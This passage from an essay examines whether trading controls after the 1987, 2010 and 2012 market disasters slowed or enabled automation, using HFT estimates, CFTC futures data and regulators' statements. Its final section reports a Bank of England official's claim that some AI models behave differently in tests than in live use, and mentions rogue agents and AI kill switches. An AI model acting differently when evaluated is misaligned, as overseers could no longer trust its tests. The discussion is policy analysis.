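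These reports are limited evidence about the disasters. By 2010 they covered only trading on the exchange, so they would miss programs that moved to or from other markets. They also counted trades in baskets of shares, and neither disaster began with one. The mutual fund sold one type of futures contract, and Knight's router bought and sold stocks one at a time. Basket traders carried on, but that is weak evidence that the traders whose methods most resembled Knight's did too.

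### High-frequency trading after 2009

Nobody reports high-frequency trading to the exchange as a separate category, and traders disagree about what it includes. *Spotlight on HFT Dims*, a Markets Media article from autumn 2016, said that ten market participants would probably give ten definitions. In 2010 CME Group, which owns the Chicago futures exchange, noted that researchers also had trouble getting data on algorithmic trading as a whole, and that one study had used the number of electronic messages sent to the New York Stock Exchange instead.

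Estimates of HFT therefore come mostly from consultants. Aite Group put HFT at 60–65% of US share trading in 2009 and 48–50% in 2016. Rosenblatt Securities estimated that HFT profits fell much further, by 80% between 2009 and 2012.

Both series start in 2009, so neither can show whether the decline began before or after May 2010. That starting point also makes the earlier period look unusually strong, because prices were still moving sharply after the financial crisis, and fast traders gain when price gaps between markets are frequent.

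Lower volume explains only some of the fall in profits. On the New York Stock Exchange, average daily volume was 44% lower in late July 2012 than in late April 2009. Suppose that all US share trading fell by as much, and that HFT's share of it had dropped to its 2016 level. HFT firms would then have traded about 56% fewer shares, but their profits fell by 80%, so they must have earned less than half as much per share. The exchange's volume is only a rough guide to the whole market, but it would have to be very wrong for lower volume to explain the whole fall.

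Competition and the cost of speed both reduce the profit on each share. For example, a firm that trades 100 million shares a day and keeps a tenth of a cent on each earns about $25 million a year. It spends $10 million of this on computers and fast data lines. If its volume halves and competition halves its margin, it earns about $6 million. It can't cut its spending on speed without losing trades to faster rivals, so it loses about $4 million a year and may close or sell itself.

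The changes among market makers on the New York exchange fit this account. Markets Media reported that Barclays, the last of the well-known investment banks to leave, sold its market-making business there to GTS in January 2016. The four remaining firms, GTS, IMC, KCG and Virtu, made markets mostly electronically. Aite's figures can't separate the effect of competition from that of the cost of speed, since each makes the other worse. Whichever mattered more, the firms that left sold their businesses to specialists in fast trading.

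New rules may also have contributed to HFT's decline. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trades fell by about 15% when the Market Access Rule's credit checks began. If fast firms did 62.5% of trading beforehand (the middle of Aite's range for 2009) and were on both sides of every trade that disappeared, their share would have dropped to 47.5 out of 85, or about 56%. The rule could therefore explain at most about half of the fall to 49%. The real effect was probably smaller, because many of the lost trades must have had a slower investor on one side.

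Other measures came too late. IEX, which delays orders by 350 microseconds to reduce the advantage of speed, did not become an exchange until August 2016. In April 2016, the SEC approved a rule requiring developers of trading algorithms to register.

HFT's share of trading can fall without human traders' share rising. A pension fund's program that splits a large order into smaller ones is algorithmic trading but not HFT, so HFT's share falls if fast firms withdraw and such programs do more of the trading.

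### Futures from 2012 to 2018

Futures have better records. Economists at the CFTC used the Chicago exchange's transaction data to classify trades by whether an automated system or a person sent each side's order. The data begin in November 2012, three months after Knight's loss, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison for any of the disasters. The first study, published in 2015, found automation rising in almost every contract it covered. Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, extended the analysis to October 2018. The table gives the automated share of volume in each two-year period.

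| Futures on | November 2014–October 2016 | November 2016–October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Stock indexes | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates, including government bonds | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Farm products | 48.5% | 55.5% |

Weighted by volume, the automated share of the exchange's futures rose from about 65% to 70%. It grew fastest where people had still done much of the trading. The share rose even though the CFTC spent most of these years considering its rule on automated trading, which it later abandoned.

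In metals, programs gained share almost entirely from people who had been entering orders on screens. In energy, nearly half of the gain came from pit trading and privately negotiated blocks, which together fell from 11.2% to 6.8% of volume.

In live cattle, trades with a program on both sides rose from 22% to 37% of volume, while trades between two people fell from 27.5% to 16%. Haynes and Roberts inferred that either manual traders were switching to programs or firms with programs were trading more, but the records are not enough to determine which.

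Large traders accounted for most of the change. Haynes and Roberts counted an account as large on any day when it traded at least 0.5% of a contract's volume. In gold, automated trading by large accounts rose from 33.7% to 50.4% of volume, and the number of accounts that ever qualified as large fell by 32%. Small accounts' automated and manual trading both fell as a share of gold volume.

There were exceptions. In the E-mini Nasdaq 100, a future on an index of mostly technology shares, the automated share of trading fell from 77.1% to 74.0%, although total volume grew by almost a third. The fall happened in the first half of 2017, and Haynes and Roberts did not explain it. Futures on coal and electricity had virtually no electronic trading, automated or manual.

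People also kept a larger role in some spread trades, in which a trader buys a contract for one expiry date and sells the same contract for another. A fund that wants to stay invested has to do this whenever its contract is about to expire. In the E-mini S&P 500, 32% of spread trading was automated, compared with 77% of ordinary trading. But by a calculation from the same data, about two-thirds of spread trading was automated in crude oil and about three-quarters in Eurodollars, a contract on short-term interest rates. Spreads make up a large share of trading in those two markets, so firms had more reason to write programs for them.

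Another study by CFTC staff, in the agency's market oversight division, found higher automated shares. Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated* reported that livestock was the only one of eight markets below 70%, whereas Haynes and Roberts put grains and oilseeds at 55% for 2016–18. The gap probably comes from a difference in counting or in the dates covered, so joining the two sets of figures into one series would give a false impression of a sudden rise in automation.

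### How much of the volume is the same contract changing hands

Fast firms' resales, which increased volume during the flash crash, also raise the automated share on ordinary days. Haynes and Roberts measured how much of large traders' buying and selling cancelled out within a minute. In the E-mini S&P 500, 65.4% of programs' trading did, compared with 1.3% of people's. By a rough calculation, these quick round trips by programs made up 37% of all volume in the contract, and leaving them out would lower the automated share from 73% to about 57%. If fast firms had responded to a disaster by reselling less often, the automated share would have fallen without any firm handing decisions back to human traders.

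These round trips are also the closest evidence in the data of delegated authority, since a person could hardly approve a purchase and a sale within the same minute, thousands of times a day. Between the two periods, they rose from 47.5% to 52.3% of large traders' volume in crude oil and from 63.0% to 68.5% in the Nasdaq contract, but slipped from 66.8% to 65.4% in the E-mini S&P 500. The Nasdaq contract was the clearest exception to the growth of automated trading, yet programs there were turning over their positions faster.

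For the rest of the volume, the records do not show how much the programs decided, because orders count as automated whether a program chose only their timing or everything about them.

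## Did the controls restrain delegation or make more of it acceptable?

The controls ended a few practices and drove out some very fast trading, but firms returned few decisions to people. It is harder to tell whether the controls encouraged firms to delegate more. Automated trading also grew in futures, where the CFTC never adopted the detailed rule it had proposed, and the industry mostly attributed automation to competition and the complexity of modern markets. Much of the growth would probably have happened without new rules.

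### What each answer predicts

| Possible answer | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The disasters and controls slowed automation | Programs lose share, or people take decisions back, after each event | Portfolio insurance shrank, and quotes and trades fell when credit checks began, but program trading's share did not fall after 2010 or 2012 |
| The controls made delegation more acceptable | Programs gain new decisions after firms tighten their limits | Automated trading grew under tighter limits, but few records show what programs could decide before and after |
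| The disasters and controls made little difference | Automation grows at a similar rate with and without a new rule | Programs' share of futures volume rose from about 65% to 70% while the CFTC's rule was still a proposal |

Growth under tighter limits does not show that the limits caused it. A better test would compare firms that have strict limits with similar firms that have loose ones, to see which gave their programs more to decide. Exchanges record orders but not the limits inside each firm, so only rougher comparisons are possible.

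### Futures and shares

The Market Access Rule has applied to US share trading since 2011 but does not cover futures, and the CFTC dropped its own detailed proposal for futures in 2020. Firms automated futures trading anyway, so they did not need a government list of controls before trusting programs with more of the market.

But futures markets also had controls. In September 2012 Chris Concannon of Virtu, a high-speed trading firm, told a Senate subcommittee that kill switches had worked on futures exchanges for many years (Senate Banking Committee, *Computerized Trading*, 2013). Brian Quintenz, a CFTC commissioner, cited surveys by the trade association FIA that found price bands and trading halts in wide use since 2010. Firms also had a reason to adopt controls while the CFTC was deciding whether to require them. The comparison therefore tests the effect of a detailed rule and can't show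 how far automation would have gone without any controls.

In September and October 2019, the data generated by trading in Eurodollar futures rose tenfold, according to press reports cited by Rostin Behnam in the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). Without a detailed rule to follow, the exchange increased its penalties for sending too many messages and cut off repeat violators. Behnam argued that a CFTC rule with message limits could have prevented the surge. He may be right, since the exchange acted only after the surge had begun. The penalties made excess messages expensive but still let programs choose their prices and quantities.

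The pandemic also favored electronic trading, for reasons unrelated to controls. Heath Tarbert, then the CFTC's chairman, pointed out that electronic markets stayed open during the lockdowns of 2020, while options pits and the floor of the New York Stock Exchange had to close. People place electronic orders too, but programs cannot bid directly in a pit.

### Why clients dropped one strategy and kept others

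Portfolio insurance declined without a ban, and no safety limit could have prevented the decline. The strategy protected a fund only if the fund could sell as much as the formula required, so a cap on sales would have removed the protection clients were paying for.

A program that sells a percentage of volume can still work with a minimum price. With one, the mutual fund's program would have stopped partway through the fall in 2010 and could have sold the remaining contracts after prices recovered. The check the SEC suggested for Knight's router would not have interfered with any correct order.

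Users seem to have abandoned a program when its failure discredited its purpose, and repaired it when a simple limit could prevent the failure. These few cases don't prove a general rule, but they help explain why the retreat after 1987 had no equivalent after 2010 or 2012. Unfiltered access also fits the pattern, because its main attraction was speed. The required checks reduced that speed, so some strategies that depended on it disappeared while slower programs continued.

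### What Knight's rivals asked for

Customers left Knight for a few days because of its weak controls, not its reliance on trading programs, since the firms they turned to were automated too.

At the Senate hearing, Concannon asked for limits on orders before they reached the market, kill switches at the exchanges as a backstop, and "drop copies", which are separate real-time records of a firm's trades sent by the exchange. He compared drop copies to the e-mail an online shop sends after a purchase. Drop copies can reveal trades that a firm's own systems have missed, but they would probably have helped Knight less than an automatic block, because Knight's staff had already noticed the position.

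Other witnesses wanted to restrict what programs could do. David Lauer, a former high-frequency trader who was advising the campaign group Better Markets, proposed a trial in which every quote had to stay in the market for at least 50 milliseconds. This would have taken a timing decision away from programs, which could no longer have cancelled a quote at any moment. Lauer also said that market structure had not changed substantially since the flash crash. He overlooked the pauses in single stocks and the ban on stub quotes, but those changes did not restrict programs' ordinary trading decisions.

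Concannon objected that a quote gives other traders a free option to trade at an old price after the value has changed. If market makers had to leave quotes standing longer, they would charge for the risk by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. He said his firm already saw this in markets with a minimum time for quotes. Larry Tabb, who ran a market research firm, agreed that trading had become faster than people could probably handle, but asked how anyone would stop it. He warned that under a minimum time, programs might send an exchange repeated requests to cancel until the time was up.

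According to Markets Media's *HFTs as Bogeymen* (2012), the securities industry's trade association, Sifma, also opposed minimum quote times and bans on high-frequency trading, but supported incentives to reduce excessive message traffic. The industry broadly accepted controls that caught mistakes or reduced congestion, and resisted those that would have stopped its programs from making profitable decisions. This resistance is unsurprising because Virtu and Sifma's members made money from fast trading, but Concannon's objection about wider spreads still deserves an answer on its merits.

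The same article quoted an analyst at the consultancy Ovum, who said firms had "no real choice" but to adopt the latest technology if they wanted to do more than buy and hold. He described automation as a response to complex and fragmented markets. In his account, firms automate because their competitors do, and better monitoring makes the result safer. This supports the view that the controls made little difference to the trend, although people who sell or study trading technology are likely to consider that technology indispensable.

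### Controls that work as fast as the programs

In *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law* (2013), Andrei Kirilenko, a former chief economist of the CFTC, and Andrew Lo, a finance professor who also chaired an investment firm, argued that controls could not simply put people back in charge, because modern trading speeds make it nearly impossible for people to manage risk during live trading. They concluded that safeguards must use the same machine-readable messages as the trading systems and operate at several levels, with people overseeing them.

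A person who spent one second approving each of the 4 million router trades behind Knight's loss would need about 139 eight-hour days to finish.

Kirilenko and Lo saw drawbacks in the broader restraints then under discussion. Banning high-frequency trading could leave too few buyers and sellers, because electronic markets had come to depend on fast firms. Allowing trades only at fixed intervals would revive an older design that most markets using it had abandoned for continuous trading. A small tax on every trade would push business to untaxed countries, as happened to Sweden between 1984 and 1990.

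The argument about speed is convincing for a router or a market maker but much weaker for slower programs. The mutual fund's program took about 20 minutes to sell its contracts in 2010, so a trader could have noticed the falling price and stopped the program. Citigroup's trader did cancel his mistaken order in 2022.

Automatic controls can also make a crisis worse, as they did in 2010 when many firms' programs stopped buying at once. Kirilenko and Lo warned that sensible decisions by individual firms could combine in this way to destabilize the system, and they wanted regulators to supervise it as a whole.

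Kirilenko and Lo's proposal would also make it easier to delegate. Once automatic safeguards replace most live supervision, a firm has less reason to pay a trader to watch each program. But they did not test whether safeguards had this effect. They attributed automation to competition and innovation, and called the drive toward faster and cheaper technology "as inexorable as it is profitable".

### Would firms have adopted the controls anyway?

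When the CFTC withdrew its proposal in 2020, Quintenz argued that exchanges and firms were already dealing with many, if not all, of the risks out of self-interest. Tarbert thought exchanges understood their own systems better than the CFTC did. He noted that futures volumes had grown by more than 50% since the agency drew up its list of controls in 2015. He wrote that resisting developments such as electronic markets was "not an option, nor should it be".

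Behnam and Dan Berkovitz both opposed the withdrawal but voted differently on the principles that the majority proposed instead. Behnam voted against them, asking whether they amounted to more than "a box to check". Berkovitz voted to publish them for comment but argued that controls at exchanges would not be enough, because effective controls must act at several stages of an order, including at the firm that sends it.

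Self-interest explains why so many firms had limits before any rule required them. It is a weaker motive when a control would slow a firm's trading, as order checks would have for firms with unfiltered access, or when other people bear part of the damage, as investors did in the flash crash.

Knight had every reason to protect itself but overlooked a fault that could ruin it. Tarbert's concern about outdated lists is reasonable, but a regulator could require firms to block excessive positions without specifying the software.

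If Quintenz was right, detailed rules would have added little to the controls firms chose for themselves. Controls could still have made a difference, because firms might have delegated less if neither they nor the exchanges had developed any.

### Do safeguards invite more risk?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the cost. A related worry is that a firm may let a program trade more because the firm expects trading controls to limit its losses.

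Suppose a firm is willing to lose $10 million in a crash and expects a crash to cost it 20% of its trading program's holdings. It lets the program hold $50 million. The firm then installs an automatic stop meant to sell everything after a 5% loss, so it raises the limit to $200 million, which keeps the planned loss at $10 million. But if the price falls too quickly for the stop to sell, the firm loses 20% of $200 million, or $40 million.

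The firm's choice may still be rational. If the stop fails in one crash out of ten, the average loss per crash rises from $10 million to $13 million, while the program can trade four times as much on ordinary days. The danger to everyone else is greater if the firm can't pay its debts after losing $40 million, or if many firms' stops send sell orders at the same time.

There is little direct evidence that trading firms behave this way. The closest case is portfolio insurance, a safeguard that the Brady task force thought had encouraged pension funds to buy more shares before the 1987 crash. The Chicago exchange's committee doubted that this mattered much. Trading fell when brokers began credit checks in 2011, which does not suggest that firms rushed to take new risks, but the data end too soon to show whether they later became bolder.

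Knight's shareholders bore most of the cost of its mistake, which should have discouraged other firms from using controls as an excuse to take reckless risks. Complacency like that of Knight's reviewers seems a more likely problem.

### Which decisions people kept

People no longer make most decisions about individual orders, but they have some new responsibilities for the programs that place them. The table compares portfolio insurance in 1987 with algorithmic trading under current practice and rules.

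| Decision | Portfolio insurance, 1987 | Algorithmic trading now |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the strategy | The client | The firm or client; in the EU, someone chosen by senior management must authorize a program's release |
| How much to trade, and when | A model calculated the amount, and a person usually approved it | Often the program, within a person's instructions |
| Limits on trading | The client chose a floor for the portfolio | Staff set limits; a US broker must control those required by the Market Access Rule |
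| When to stop | A manager could withhold the next order | An automatic limit stops the program, or a person uses a kill switch |
| When to restart | The manager decided | The firm decides; US halt rules don't require a person to approve each program |

In the US, the chief executive's annual certificate and the registration of algorithm designers make somebody answerable for a trading program, but the program still makes the trading decisions.

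People probably have the best chance to take over decisions from a program after it stops, as they did at some firms for a few minutes in 2010. But a firm may also automate the restart.

People therefore make fewer kinds of trading decisions, but mostly because of competition and faster markets. ESMA now considers professional trading without computer algorithms an exception. If the controls contributed, they probably did so by letting people supervise a program through limits and alerts, which is easier than watching each trade.

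### Machine learning and AI agents

Regulators are now considering whether the older controls suit machine-learning trading systems, which derive their rules from data. Some are also preparing for AI agents, which can take a series of actions without a person directing each one. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly.

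Traders are more cautious about the pace. In November 2026 they told Risk.net that agents able to do their jobs were a long way off, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Traders have an obvious interest in believing this. But if firms are holding back because they fear an agent might misbehave, that fear is restraining delegation before agents have caused a trading disaster.

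European rules on algorithmic trading already cover machine-learning strategies, but not systems that only suggest a trade for a person to carry out. Suppose a system reads company reports and suggests that Coca-Cola shares look cheap. If a trader then chooses to buy 10,000 shares and enters the order by hand, the rules do not apply. They do apply if the system sets the quantity and the trader only approves it.

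ESMA's briefing, which is nonbinding guidance, covers changes to such systems after their release. Firms must approve and record every material change to a trading algorithm, and ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes that may require new tests. It also warns that small adjustments can add up. If each weekly retraining made a program's typical order 2% larger, its orders would be 2.8 times as large after a year.

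A firm that buys its algorithm from another company remains responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. This extends the idea of a kill switch to software the firm did not write. Systems that meet the EU AI Act's definition of AI must also comply with that law.

Some of the older controls suit AI agents better than others. A price or credit check works on an AI agent's order like any other, because it does not depend on why the order was sent. Testing a program before its release is less reassuring if the program behaves differently in the live market, and Breeden said there was evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real situations. Firms may therefore have to rely more on limits on what an agent can do and less on someone's approval of its design.

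She also considered it unrealistic to involve a person in every action an agent takes. Agents that respond similarly to the same event could make a market fall faster, so the Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to see which designs encourage herding. The Bank is also exploring market-wide safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, for use if faulty AI models cause a crash.

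A safeguard that stopped only AI agents could repeat the problem of 2010, when many buyers withdrew but sellers did not. Halting all trading would avoid this, but it would restrict people as much as agents.

Seers (2026) described Breeden's speech as a change after years of officials insisting that existing rules were sufficient. In January, members of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee had criticized the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. The two regulators agreed in April to take steps in response, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

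Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority, has said that the usual rulemaking cycle does not suit technology that changes within weeks or months. In The News' *AI outpaces regulation, Europe's top bankers and regulators warn*, he called for new tools and closer cooperation with the market. The CFTC's majority made a similar argument in 2020. Cooperation may help regulators learn about new systems sooner, but they would still need to check firms' claims about their controls.
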